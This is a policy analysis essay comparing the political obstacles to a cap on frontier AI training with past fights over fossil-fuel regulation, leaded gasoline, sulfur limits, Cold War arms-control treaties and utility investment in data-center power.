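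A short lifespan limits how long polluting equipment stays in use, but doesn't make it cheap to replace early. Cars last a third as long as coal plants, but each emits only a few tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so the carbon price has to be enormous before anyone would scrap a working car and buy a new one.

The same is true of AI chips. If a chip earns $3,000 a year more from training than from serving chatbot users, the owner would switch only if a tax on training exceeded that amount. Waiting for the chip to wear out would cost the owner nothing but would take about five years.

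### What existing power plants have already committed

*Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimates that existing infrastructure will emit 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if its owners run it for a normal lifetime. Power plants that companies had proposed or begun to build would add 188 billion. The world could emit only 420 to 580 billion tonnes more and still have a reasonable chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. In 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, gave nearly the same estimates, 660 billion tonnes for existing infrastructure and 850 billion with planned infrastructure included.

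These totals depend heavily on how long owners keep their equipment and how much they use it. Existing equipment would emit 226 billion tonnes with short lifetimes and light use, and 1,479 billion with long lifetimes and heavy use.

Tong and colleagues also estimated that the equipment is worth about $22 trillion. Power plants and industrial equipment account for 79% of the committed emissions but less than a quarter of that value, about $5 trillion, or roughly $10 of assets for each tonne of carbon dioxide. Replacing the equipment would cost far more, but the loss to existing owners is small compared with most estimates of the damage from climate change. Governments have mostly left the plants running anyway, so the value of the assets cannot be the only reason.

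Once companies have built the $3 trillion of infrastructure they have committed to, the AI industry could own assets worth as much as all the world's fossil-fuel power plants and heavy industrial equipment.

In 2018, the average coal plant was 11 years old in China and 40 years old in the United States, so a rule closing all coal plants at once would have taken far more future income from Chinese owners. AI chips are young in every country that has many of them, so although countries may disagree about limits, few will do so because their chips have more years left than a rival's.

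### Owners on both sides

Colgan, Green and Hale argue in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (2021) that conflicts between asset owners matter more in climate politics than free riding. Most accounts used to emphasize free riding, in which each country hopes that the others will cut emissions while it does nothing. Climate policy reduces the value of assets that cause climate change, such as oil fields and coal plants, while climate change itself will damage assets such as beach houses and fisheries. Each group of owners wants policies that protect its own assets at the other's expense.

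In this theory, a group's political power rises and falls with the value of its assets. A policy that shrinks the coal industry also shrinks its lobbying budget, which makes the next policy easier to pass. If the industry blocks the policy, it keeps the money it needs to block the next one. The fight is worst when owners could lose everything and have no other use for their assets, which Colgan and colleagues call "existential politics". In Belchatow, a Polish town of about 60,000 people, one company employs 8,000 people in coal mining and power, and the rest of the town depends indirectly on those jobs.

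Free riding and obstruction can look alike from outside. A free rider would welcome emissions cuts by other countries, but Saudi Arabia would not, because it sells them oil. It has tried to undermine the scientific report behind the 1.5°C target. AI could produce both kinds of opponent. A country that wants to win the AI race would welcome a limit on its rivals, while a country that mainly sells chips would lose from a limit on any country.

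Owners of assets vulnerable to climate change organized late. Until the mid-1990s most of them didn't know they were at risk, and environmental groups did the campaigning. By 2017 investors holding $22 trillion were asking governments to keep supporting the Paris climate agreement. Colgan and colleagues count a worker's skills as an asset, so the equivalent group for AI would include translators and programmers as well as publishers and software companies. Many of them already know that AI threatens their income, but they may prefer payment, or rules on how employers use AI, to a cap on AI training.

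A training cap would threaten the survival of fewer companies than climate policy does, mainly those that only develop frontier models. Amazon, for example, would still have its retail and ordinary cloud businesses.

Fossil-fuel interests also had allies in both major parties in many countries. Mildenberger calls this "double representation", in which industrial unions afraid of losing jobs influenced the left and business associations worried about costs influenced the right. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Labor, Business, and the Political Barriers to Climate Action* (2021), he argues that climate policy also split each side, because teachers and coal miners had different interests, as did banks and steelmakers. Supporters of climate laws could not rely on either party to stay united. The AI industry has no mass union, so its support on the left would have to come from others, such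 as construction workers or politicians who want local tax revenue.

Companies that emit little themselves can also oppose limits. PoliSciData's *Beyond Heavy Industry*, a summary of a journal study, attributes 66% of US climate lobbying to industries that do not emit carbon dioxide directly. Many of them sell to or buy from industries that do.

### The lobbying over one climate bill

The Waxman-Markey bill came closer than any earlier US proposal to capping the whole country's greenhouse gas emissions. It would have cut emissions to 17% below 2005 levels by 2020 and 80% below by 2050. The government would have issued a fixed number of emission permits, which companies could trade. The House of Representatives passed the bill in the summer of 2009, but it died in the Senate the next year.

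Companies spent over $700 million lobbying on the Waxman–Markey bill, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago. The economists Meng and Rode (2019) tried to measure the effect of this spending.

They first needed to know which companies would gain or lose, without relying on the companies' own claims. They used a prediction market, where people bet on whether Congress would pass such a law. If a bet that pays $1 costs 50 cents, bettors think the chance is about 50%. Suppose the price rises to 60 cents and an oil company's shares fall 0.4% more than movements in the wider market would explain. A ten-point rise in the bill's chances has cost the company 0.4% of its value, so a rise from no chance to certain passage would cost it about 4%.

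Meng and Rode then compared these estimates with lobbying records. Companies with more at stake spent more, whether they expected to gain or lose. *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds* (Gabbatiss, 2019) lists Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford among the expected losers. General Electric and Pacific Gas and Electric, which expected to gain, were among the biggest spenders. As a group, the companies that expected to gain outspent those that expected to lose.

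Lobbying by companies that stood to lose from the bill had more effect per dollar, however. Using a model in which companies compete to influence Congress, Meng and Rode estimated that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%. They valued the climate damage from the bill's failure at $467 billion, so the 13-point drop amounts to about $60 billion in expected damage.

This evidence supports the view that investment leads to opposition, but it does not show that lobbying caused the bill to fail. Taken literally, the estimates imply that the bill had a 45% chance of failing without any lobbying and a 58% chance with it, so lobbying would explain only 13 of every 58 failures, or about 22%.

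The 13-point effect is also a model estimate, because no one can observe how Congress would have voted without lobbying. McMahon notes in *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion* that the study covers only publicly traded companies, which accounted for about 86% of the lobbying spending. The study also could not separate the effect of lobbying from that of other events, such as the BP oil spill and the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, which left the Democrats without the 60th vote they needed to overcome a filibuster.

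Lobbying against the bill was still worth far more to companies than it cost. Meng's *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy* estimated that the bill would have reduced the value of listed companies by $150 billion. Lowering its chances by 13 percentage points was therefore worth about $19.5 billion to their shareholders, or 28 times what both sides spent. Companies may not have spent more partly because each hoped others would pay. emLab's *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy*, a page from Meng's research group, also reports that additional lobbying had less and less effect.

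The firms that stood to lose from regulation lobbied more effectively, perhaps because they were better organized or better informed. Meng and Rode suggest both explanations but did not have the data to test them. If opponents of AI limits also lobby more effectively, support from a few laboratories would not cancel out equal spending by chip makers against the limits.

The companies in legislators' districts also influenced their votes. *Who Governs Climate Change?* found that House members were less likely to vote for the bill if their districts had more carbon-intensive companies, and more likely to if their districts had more clean-technology companies. The study used the boom in shale drilling to check that the companies were causing this difference. Conservative members responded more strongly to local business, though organized public opinion could weaken the effect. This is the best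 evidence so far that a large data center could change how the local representative votes. But data centers employ fewer people than most of the businesses in that study, so the effect may be smaller.

Opposition to climate policy remains better funded than support for it. Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2026) found in *Corporate Climate Lobbying* that US-listed companies spend an average of $267,000 a year lobbying against climate policy and $195,000 lobbying for it. Opponents tend to have carbon-intensive businesses and supporters more green inventions, which is consistent with both sides protecting what they own.

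Researchers disagree about how to treat companies that lose from climate policy. Meng and Rode recommend giving more free emissions permits to the companies most likely to fight a bill. Green, in *Existential Politics*, thinks carbon pricing and similar policies already give fossil-fuel owners too much. She would use tax, finance and trade rules to weaken those owners and create more owners of green assets.

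### Fighting a law after it passes

Opponents of a law can still fight it after it passes. In *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), the political scientist Leah Stokes studied clean-energy laws in Texas, Kansas, Arizona and Ohio. Many utilities did little to stop these laws at first because nobody knew how much the laws would change. Stokes calls this uncertainty the "fog of enactment". Once utilities began losing customers to wind and solar power, they and their allies worked to weaken or repeal the laws.

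Ohio passed a renewable energy requirement in 2008, froze it in 2014 and cut it in 2019. The 2019 law also made electricity customers subsidize two nuclear plants and some old coal plants. In 2020 federal prosecutors charged the speaker of the state's House with taking part in a bribery scheme, and a jury convicted him in 2023. The utility FirstEnergy and its affiliates had paid about $60 million to a group he controlled.

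Kansas made its renewable electricity requirement voluntary in 2015. Utilities in Arizona and elsewhere also fought the rules that let households with solar panels sell electricity back to the grid. The laws had created new solar and wind companies with a reason to defend them, but those companies were much weaker than the utilities at the time and could not prevent these retreats.

A training cap would be vulnerable in similar ways. Companies might accept a compute threshold that affects nobody yet, then campaign to raise it when their next model is about to cross it. Regulators would also have to update the threshold as algorithms improve, and each update would give opponents another chance to weaken it. If the cap tightened automatically unless legislators voted to stop it, the companies would have the harder task of winning that vote.

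### Leaded gasoline: fifty years of delay

General Motors researchers discovered in 1921 that adding lead to gasoline stopped engines from knocking. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. In 1924 five workers died after exposure to the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. Ethyl, the company that made the additive, suspended sales the next year. A government committee then found no good grounds for a ban but recommended further research, and Ethyl resumed sales in 1926.

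Industry paid for most of that research over the next four decades. Its leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, argued that the lead in people's bodies was natural and harmless at ordinary levels, and that critics should have to prove otherwise. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that people carried far more lead than their ancestors had.

The car industry made the decisive change when it adopted catalytic converters, which lead ruins, to meet the pollution limits in the Clean Air Act of 1970. Car makers then needed gas stations to sell unleaded fuel. General Motors had helped found Ethyl but sold its share in 1962, so it had little reason to protect the company. The US government began phasing out lead in gasoline in the 1970s. It tightened the limit sharply in 1985, after studies linked falling lead in gasoline to falling lead in people's blood, and banned lead in fuel for road vehicles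 from 1996.

Ethyl's investment was small by the oil industry's standards. The company held off regulation for so long mainly because it controlled the evidence and because no powerful industry wanted lead removed from gasoline. AI companies likewise know more about their models than anyone else, so outside evaluators could have more influence on the politics of AI limits than their modest powers suggest.

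### Sulfur limits: a cap that let the plants keep running

US coal plants were an enormous sunk investment in 1990, when Congress capped emissions of sulfur dioxide, which causes acid rain. Earlier bills to cap it had failed throughout the 1980s. The new law permanently capped power plants' emissions at about half their 1980 level, and it passed the House 401 to 25 and the Senate 89 to 10.

Two changes in leadership made the vote possible. President George H. W. Bush supported a cap, whereas Ronald Reagan had not. In the Senate, George Mitchell of Maine, where acid rain was damaging lakes and forests, had replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as majority leader.

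The design then reduced the opposition. The government gave most of the permits to existing plants for free, and owners could choose to install equipment to remove the sulfur, buy permits from cleaner plants, or burn low-sulfur coal from Wyoming, which railroads had begun to deliver cheaply. Few owners had to close a plant, and the cap cost much less than the industry had predicted. Miners of high-sulfur coal, who had less influence than the utilities, bore much of the loss.

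Earlier sulfur rules show the danger of exempting existing assets. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set strict standards for new power plants and much looser ones for old plants. This made new plants more expensive to build, so utilities kept dirty old plants open longer. A rule that restricted only new AI chips could similarly make old chips more valuable and delay their retirement.

The sulfur cap is the most encouraging precedent for a training cap that does not restrict inference, because both let owners keep using what they had built. But free permits for existing chips would not replace the growth that AI investors have paid for, whereas nobody had bought utility shares hoping that sulfur emissions would keep growing.

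### How AI differs from fossil fuels

| | Fossil fuels | Frontier AI | Effect on AI limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset life | About 45 years for a coal plant | About 5 or 6 years for most chips, decades for buildings | Easier |
| Number of owners | Thousands of companies, many governments and over a billion vehicle owners | A few cloud companies and laboratories | Easier to enforce, harder to outlobby |
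| Workforce | Tens of millions worldwide | Thousands at the laboratories, and few at each finished data center | Easier |
| Substitutes | Wind, solar and nuclear plants make the same electricity | Existing models can do only part of what better ones would | Harder |
| Public dependence | Nearly everyone, every day | Growing for existing models, none for models that nobody has trained | Easier for a cap than for a shutdown |
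| Visible harm | Smog, floods and heat waves | Some security breaches, but the worst harms are predictions | Harder |

The small number of data center owners is probably the biggest practical advantage for regulators. Inspectors can visit a few hundred large data centers, but no government could inspect every car. Having so few owners also makes it easier for them to organize against a limit, as Olson's theory predicts. The concentration would therefore help a government that already has the votes for a cap but hinder one that still needs them.

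An industry with few workers can still have strong political support. US coal mines employ only about 40,000 people, but politicians still compete to defend them because the jobs support whole towns and are part of how people there see themselves. No town has had a data center long enough for residents to identify with it in this way.

Companies that sell a substitute for a product have a reason to support limits on it. Solar companies, for example, lobby for climate policy because they sell an alternative to coal. No company sells an alternative to more capable AI in quite the same way, although companies that build products on existing models might welcome a pause that kept those products from becoming obsolete.

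The fossil-fuel and AI industries are also becoming connected. NRDC's *The Global AI Buildout Needs Energy Transition Guardrails* cites a count of 114 gigawatts of on-site gas power for data centers, planned or already running, with nearly 90% of it in the United States. Energy policy alone is unlikely to slow frontier training. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) models a government that chooses how much renewable power to provide and an AI developer that then chooses how capable a model to build. As long as extra computing brings nearly proportional gains and customers pay ever more for better models, the developer builds the most capable model it can, even if that requires burning fossil fuels.

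The most serious disadvantage for supporters of AI limits is that the harm they want to prevent is not yet visible. Acid rain had already damaged lakes in Maine when Congress acted, and scientists could measure lead in children's blood. An AI company can truthfully say that no model has caused a catastrophe. A serious accident could change public opinion quickly, as Chernobyl strengthened German support for renewable power. But a limit adopted afterward would be too late to prevent that accident.

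## How defense contractors and weapons laboratories affected Cold War arms control

Cold War arms control is a closer precedent for international limits on frontier AI than the fossil-fuel industry's campaigns, which mostly targeted national laws. Rival governments had to agree on arms limits while officials on each side argued that the weapons industry kept their country safe. The United States and the Soviet Union still signed several agreements. To win support for them at home, American presidents repeatedly promised money for new weapons or for the laboratories that designed them.

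### Why one weapons contract led to the next

In *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, first published in 1973, Kurth (1984) tested several explanations for US weapons purchases under Presidents Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon. One was his own "follow-on imperative". An aircraft plant has trained workers and specialized tools that are of little use for anything else, so as one contract nears its end, the government comes under pressure to give the plant another, usually for something similar. General Dynamics' plant in Fort Worth, for example, finished building the B-58 bomber in 1962, and the company won the contract for the F-111 the same year. Kurth also described a "bail-out imperative", in which the government gives work to a weapons maker in financial trouble.

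The pressure continued after the Cold War. As the Air Force prepared to choose the maker of a new bomber, Fortune (2015) quoted an analyst who warned that two of the three remaining makers of combat aircraft, Northrop Grumman and Boeing, were running out of work. Only Northrop got the contract, so needing work does not guarantee a company an order.

Rosen (1973), in *Testing the Theory of the Military-Industrial Complex*, a collection of studies, concluded that industry pressure matters most when a weapon is ready to move from research to production. A project passes that point easily if large production lines are idle, so Rosen recommended making such decisions when factories are busy. By the same reasoning, chip makers would object least to a limit on AI while they have more orders than they can fill.

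Kurth's theory fitted poorly with the decision to put several warheads on one missile, each with its own target (a system called MIRV). He thought military strategy and rivalry within the government explained that decision better.

### The iron triangle and the B-1 bomber

*The Politics of Defense Contracting* (Adams, 1981) studies eight large contractors and calls the alliance behind a weapon the "iron triangle". Its three sides are the armed service that wants the weapon, the contractor that builds it, and the members of Congress who approve the money and whose districts get the work.

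The B-1 bomber could fly deep into the Soviet Union at treetop height. It eventually cost $28 billion and provided contracts to 5,200 companies in 48 states, according to Kotz in *The Chesapeake Bay goose hunt, the beautiful secretary*. Federal law prohibited Air Force officers from lobbying Congress, but in 1975 officers met at the Pentagon with lobbyists for Rockwell, the main contractor. They went through Congress member by member and chose the person most likely to persuade each one. They assigned Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee to the lobbyist for Avco, which had a subcontract worth up to $1 billion to build the wings in Nashville.

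Jimmy Carter had promised during his campaign to oppose the B-1 bomber. In June 1977 he canceled its production and chose cruise missiles that older bombers could fire from a safe distance. The House backed him on production funding by only 202 votes to 199. In Responsible Statecraft's *When Carter killed the B-1 Bomber*, Adams attributes the bomber's defeat mostly to the Air Force's lack of enthusiasm. The Air Force's budget was shrinking after the Vietnam War, and it wanted new fighters more than the B-1. Its officers still lobbied members at the door of the House to save the bomber, but the service didn't press the White House hard.

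The cancellation of the B-1 was also incomplete. Congress provided more than $400 million for further research, and the Pentagon kept flying the four test aircraft in case it needed the bomber later. In the 1980 election, Ronald Reagan cited the cancellation as evidence of Carter's weakness. In October 1981, he announced that the government would buy 100 B-1s and 132 of the newer B-2 stealth bombers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Tale of Two Bombers* (2006).

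President Carter canceled the B-1 bomber in 1977 despite its contracts in 48 states, but the research money and test aircraft that remained made it much easier to revive. A pause in AI training that left the research teams and data centers in place would be similarly easy for a new government to end.

### What presidents offered for each treaty

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, so presidents wanted the military's support before they asked for it.

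| Agreement | Main opponents or skeptics | What the president offered them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Military leaders and weapons scientists | Underground tests and more money for the laboratories | Approved 80 to 19 |
| ABM Treaty and SALT I, 1972 | Military leaders and conservative senators | New submarines, bombers and cruise missiles | ABM Treaty approved 88 to 2 |
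| Carter's complete test ban, 1977–1980 | Laboratories, military leaders and the Energy Department | A shorter ban and a program to check old warheads | Never finished |
| SALT II, 1979 | Conservative senators and former officials | The MX missile | Never put to a vote |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | Republican senators, with the laboratories lukewarm | About $4.5 billion a year to maintain warheads without tests | Rejected 48 to 51 in 1999 |
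| New START, 2010 | Republican senators | About $85 billion over ten years for laboratories and warhead plants | Approved 71 to 26 |

**The 1963 test ban.** By the late 1950s, radioactive fallout from nuclear tests had created strong public support for a ban. DeWitt (1983), a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory who wanted a complete ban, describes how his colleagues resisted one. In 1957 Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence told President Eisenhower that the Soviet Union could cheat, and that American scientists needed more tests to develop "clean" bombs without fallout. They expected to have these bombs within seven years, but 26 years later there were still none. Studies from the laboratories also suggested that a 300-kiloton explosion in a large underground cavity might register on instruments elsewhere as a one-kiloton explosion.

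President Kennedy settled for a treaty that banned tests in the air, in space and under water. In return for the Joint Chiefs of Staff's support, he promised aggressive underground testing and more money for the laboratories, according to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*. He put the main promises in writing in his *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963), adding that the United States would improve its detection of foreign tests and stay ready to resume testing in the atmosphere. Such promises became known as treaty safeguards.

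The United States carried out nearly 700 nuclear tests after the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, about twice as many as before. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, concludes that the treaty helped both superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. The treaty also ended most of the fallout from testing, which benefited public health, but Kimball and Boese note that this success reduced public pressure for a complete ban.

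The 1972 ABM Treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defense sites each, and SALT I, signed the same year, froze their numbers of ballistic missile launchers for five years. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Congress that he could not support the agreements unless Congress also paid for the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. He also requested money for a new submarine-launched cruise missile, and limits on cruise missiles later became one of the hardest issues in the SALT II talks. SALT I did not restrict MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at different targets, so both countries added thousands of warheads while it was in force.

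But the ABM Treaty did restrict an industry that had already started building missile defenses. The United States abandoned a half-built site in Montana. In 1975 the House voted to close the only finished site, in North Dakota, one day after it became fully operational. The program had cost about $6 billion.

In 1974, two years after SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the size of underground nuclear tests. Ernest Graves, an Army general who helped negotiate the treaty, recalled a proposed limit of 50 kilotons. The weapons laboratories said that limit would make it hard to improve their weapon designs, and the final limit was 150 kilotons.

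President Carter wanted to ban all nuclear tests permanently. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that designed American warheads, replied that without tests they could not be confident that existing warheads would still work. The Joint Chiefs relied on this opinion. General David Jones gave it as one of his two reasons for opposing the ban, along with the difficulty of detecting cheating, according to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee* (1978).

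Leonard (2017) describes how Carter shortened the proposed nuclear test ban. In May 1978 he reduced it to five years, a period in which few warheads were likely to develop problems. Energy Secretary James Schlesinger, whose department ran the laboratories, still objected. In July Carter reduced it to three years, though he refused to allow the tests of three to five kilotons that the Energy Department wanted. No certified American weapon had ever failed to explode, and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance asked why the laboratories had not been routinely testing weapons from the stockpile if such tests were so important.

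The laboratories also worried about losing staff. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Energy Schlesinger*, Schlesinger (1978) warned that good designers would be hard to keep even during a three-year ban. He asked for the resources to restart testing and proof that the country was determined to restart it. In Coate and Morris's model, a temporary ban can become permanent because people move into other work. The assurances Schlesinger wanted would have kept the designers in place until the ban ended. AI companies facing a temporary cap might ask for similar help to keep their best researchers.

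Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, and Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, met Carter for almost two hours in 1978. Agnew later told Mulkin, in *The View from San Diego*, that there was "no question" they had "turned Carter around" on a nuclear test ban. Documents collected in *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr 2010) suggest he was exaggerating. In September Carter still wanted a three-year ban and hoped to conclude it at the same time as SALT II. His advisers feared that the test ban would cost SALT II votes in the Senate. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended the chances of both. Carter had approved the MX missile six months earlier, but that was not enough to save SALT II.

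Before the Senate voted on the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, Bill Clinton offered the weapons laboratories a replacement for testing, called stockpile stewardship. Scientists would check aging warheads with supercomputers, powerful lasers and experiments that produced no nuclear explosion. The program gave weapons designers difficult and interesting work that a test ban would allow.

The laboratories' earlier warnings made it harder to win support for the test ban treaty. In an account published by PBS, the physicist Frank von Hippel recalls a debate within the administration about carrying out 15 more tests before a ban. He found the technical case for them very weak, but some officials feared that senators who had heard for years that such tests were essential might reject a ban if the administration skipped them.

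In 1999 conservative Republicans forced a Senate vote on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty before Clinton had made a serious case for it, and the treaty fell far short of the two-thirds majority it needed. The weapons laboratories kept their new stockpile stewardship program, and the United States continued the moratorium on nuclear tests that it had begun in 1992.

The 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Senator Jon Kyl led the Republicans who demanded more money for the weapons laboratories and warhead plants. Barack Obama promised it, along with replacements for aging missiles, submarines and bombers. Kyl voted against the treaty anyway, but 13 Republicans voted for it. The treaty expired in February 2026, while the United States was still building the replacements.

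### The Soviet defense industry

Soviet weapons makers had budgets and careers to protect, even without shareholders or competitive elections. In the late 1960s two missile designers, Mikhail Yangel and Vladimir Chelomei, competed to build the next large missile. Their rivalry split the leadership, which eventually approved both designs, much as Reagan later approved both the B-1 and B-2 bombers.

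Weapons officials also took part in negotiations. Igor Morokhov, who led the Soviet delegation in Carter's test ban talks, ran a program that used nuclear explosions for civilian purposes. The Soviet side insisted on exempting these explosions from the ban. American negotiators replied that nobody could prevent a country from learning about weapons from such explosions, and that India would not join a treaty that allowed only some countries to conduct them. Leonard reports that Vance and Paul Warnke, the chief American arms control official, thought Morokhov's two jobs were a main reason for the deadlock.

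They advised Carter to bypass Morokhov. Carter raised the issue with the Soviet foreign minister in October 1977, and a month later the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered to halt the explosions for three years. The episode suggests that a state-owned industry can still resist limits, but that a leader who wants an agreement can overrule it. In talks about AI, a government might likewise send officials whose main job is to develop AI.

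### Who had the most influence over the treaties

Contractors affected which weapons the government bought, but examples of treaties they stopped are much harder to find. Burr attributes the repeated failure of efforts to ban all nuclear tests to the Joint Chiefs, the weapons laboratories, doubts about detecting secret tests, skeptical members of Congress and worsening relations with Moscow. He does not mention contractors. The US chemical industry even supported the treaty banning chemical weapons.

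Contractors do not own the weapons they have sold, so when a treaty eliminates those weapons, they can lose only future orders. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-based intermediate-range missiles, including two American types that had only recently entered service. The manufacturers had already been paid for those missiles, and the Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. Chip makers are in the same position as these manufacturers, but cloud companies are not, because they own their chips.

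The laboratories had more influence than contractors partly because they seemed to have less to gain. The government owned them, and the University of California ran Los Alamos and Livermore. Agnew told Mulkin that people trusted laboratory scientists because they had "nothing personal to gain", and that officials were more suspicious of him after he became president of a company that built nuclear reactors. DeWitt did not think the laboratories were disinterested. Livermore had more than 7,000 employees and a proposed budget of $584 million for 1984, and a test ban threatened their work. But because the evidence was secret, few outsiders could challenge what the directors told presidents.

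AI companies have a similar advantage in knowledge, but their executives and many of their researchers own shares, so politicians have an obvious reason to doubt them when they argue against limits.

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, founded in 1961, gave presidents another source of advice. James Goodby, who worked there during the 1963 negotiations, thinks a small agency with direct access to the president can play a role that larger departments cannot. The government merged the agency into the State Department in April 1999, six months before the Senate rejected the test ban.

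In Congress, ideology seems to have mattered more than local defense contracts. Rosen reports that members whose districts depended on defense work were not significantly more hawkish than others. The political scientist James Lindsay reached a similar conclusion in 1990 about votes on nuclear weapons programs. By contrast, local companies influenced House votes on the Waxman-Markey climate bill.

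Contractors may still have had some influence. When a company spreads its subcontracts over 48 states, nearly every member of Congress has something to protect, so comparing districts will show little difference even if the contracts affect every member. Rosen also argues that people who make a living from weapons come to see foreign threats as larger than they are, and that their view spreads to policymakers. Contractors could influence a treaty vote this way without lobbying on it.

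### What a similar bargain would cost for AI

The safeguards probably cost less than their budgets suggest, because much of the spending would have happened without a treaty. The Navy was already planning the Trident submarine before SALT I, and the missiles and submarines that Obama agreed to replace were getting old. The spending also did not guarantee ratification. SALT II was never ratified, and the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999.

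With AI, concessions made to win support for a limit could defeat its purpose. New Trident submarines did not weaken the ABM Treaty, because they were not missile defenses. But if a government banned the largest training runs and funded more research on algorithms to satisfy the companies and the military, better algorithms would soon make the limit meaningless. As with the 1963 treaty, the most visible activity would stop, the public would lose interest, and development would continue.

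Stockpile stewardship is a better model, because it paid scientists for work that a test ban allowed. For AI, a government could pay researchers to study the safety of existing models. Clinton offered $4.5 billion a year, worth about $9 billion today. In early 2026 Anthropic alone was spending about $13 billion a year on computing for purposes other than serving customers, though a cap would save it much of that. No program of this size could make up for losing the growth that AI investors expect.

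The armed forces might ask for an exemption for military AI. This exemption would probably have little effect on the budget, but it could prevent an international agreement for the same reason that the United States rejected the exemption the Soviet Union wanted for civilian nuclear explosions. A model trained for military planning could also be good at civilian work, including research on better AI, so a rival would have little reason to believe that an exempt training run was harmless.

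The least harmful safeguards for an AI agreement would be better monitoring and a plan for what to do if another country cheated. Kennedy offered both in 1963. However, a country that keeps its chips and researchers ready to resume training can also break the agreement quickly.

### How AI companies differ from weapons makers

A company that makes nuclear weapons has only one customer, its government. The economist Mary Kaldor, whose work The New York Review of Books discussed, argued that this encourages companies to build ever more elaborate weapons, because the government cares more about performance than about production costs. But the government can also end a program by no longer buying. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the US government bought only 21 of the 132 B-2 bombers it had planned, and Northrop could not sell the rest to anyone else.

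AI companies sell to businesses and to about a billion people, so they could keep training new models even if the US government canceled all its contracts with them. To stop the training, the government would have to ban it by law. The companies' customers could also object to a limit, whereas the B-1 bomber had no users outside the government.

Warheads bring in no revenue, so a treaty that prevents them from being built saves the government money, whereas limits on AI could reduce tax receipts. AI companies can also pay for lobbying from their sales and don't have to wait for Congress to approve funding each year.

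But those sales could continue under a training cap, whereas canceling a bomber left its manufacturer with an idle factory.

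## Whether utilities, energy developers and host regions will defend the buildout

Like the B-1 bomber, the AI buildout brings money to many groups outside the companies that lead it, including power companies, construction workers and county governments. Axios' *AI Infrastructure Coalition launches to push pro-AI policies* (2025) describes a lobbying coalition that promised to represent energy providers and private equity firms as well as chip and model makers. But most of these groups earn money from data centers whatever the computers inside are doing, so they have a much stronger reason to fight a ban on construction than a cap on training.

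### How a utility profits from building

In much of the United States, one regulated company supplies electricity to each area and a state commission sets its prices. The utility passes fuel and other running costs on to customers without a markup. It earns its profit on the **rate base**, the money it has invested in plants, lines and substations, less depreciation. The commission allows shareholders to earn a set percentage on the part of that investment they financed.

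Suppose a utility builds a $1 billion power plant, borrowing half the money and raising the other half from shareholders. If the allowed return is 10%, shareholders earn $50 million in the first year. If the plant loses value evenly over 30 years, the annual profit falls to $25 million after 15 years, and the total profit is about $775 million. The utility would earn none of this if it made the plant unnecessary by persuading a data center to use less power at busy times.

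The $50 million overstates how much the utility gains. If shareholders could earn 8% on equally risky investments elsewhere, their gain is only 2% of the investment, or $10 million in the first year. If a utility's allowed return is no higher than the return investors demand, it has little reason to want a bigger rate base, though its executives may still prefer to run a bigger company.

In states such as Ohio and Pennsylvania, the local utility owns the power lines, while competing companies own the power plants and sell electricity at market prices. The plant owners earn more when power is scarce. PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 states, pays them to be available when demand is high. The price it pays rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2024 to about $270 for the next year, partly because PJM expected more demand from data centers. For a plant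 credited with 1,000 megawatts, that raised these annual payments from about $11 million to $99 million, even if the owner built nothing new.

The money came from electricity customers, so the price rise also created opponents. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, filed a complaint that led PJM to cap the price in its next auctions.

### Who pays if the data center leaves

If the data center in the first example closed after five years, $833 million of the plant's cost would remain in the rate base. Depreciation, interest, profit and taxes would come to about $107 million the next year. If the commission let the utility recover all of that from a million other customers, each would pay about $107, less a share of whatever the plant earned by selling its power elsewhere.

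State commissions sometimes let utilities charge customers for abandoned projects. In 2017 two South Carolina utilities abandoned a pair of half-built nuclear reactors after spending about $9 billion, and the state commission later let one of them charge its customers about $2.3 billion over 20 years. Other commissions have made shareholders bear such losses, so a utility can't be sure of getting its money back.

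Utilities and commissions have begun to shift this risk to data centers through **large-load tariffs**, special terms for customers that use a lot of power. Ohio's commission approved one for the utility AEP Ohio in July 2025. For up to 12 years, a large new data center must pay for at least 85% of the power it signs up for, even if it uses less. After AEP Ohio introduced the tariff, data center requests in its queue fell from more than 30 gigawatts to 13. Virginia's commission approved similar terms for Dominion, with 14-year contracts.

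That fall supports a claim by Brettell and Berkowitz, who advise energy and infrastructure companies. They write that many utilities are resisting technology companies' speculative forecasts because building too much would burden existing customers. A utility profits from building, but it must answer to its regulatory commission if the expected customer never arrives.

These tariffs cover only part of the risk, because a 12-year contract would end with $600 million of the $1 billion plant still unpaid. The tariffs also affect who would fight a limit on AI. If a limit left a data center unused in its third year, the tenant would still owe nine years of minimum payments, so the tenant would have more to lose than without the tariff, and the utility less.

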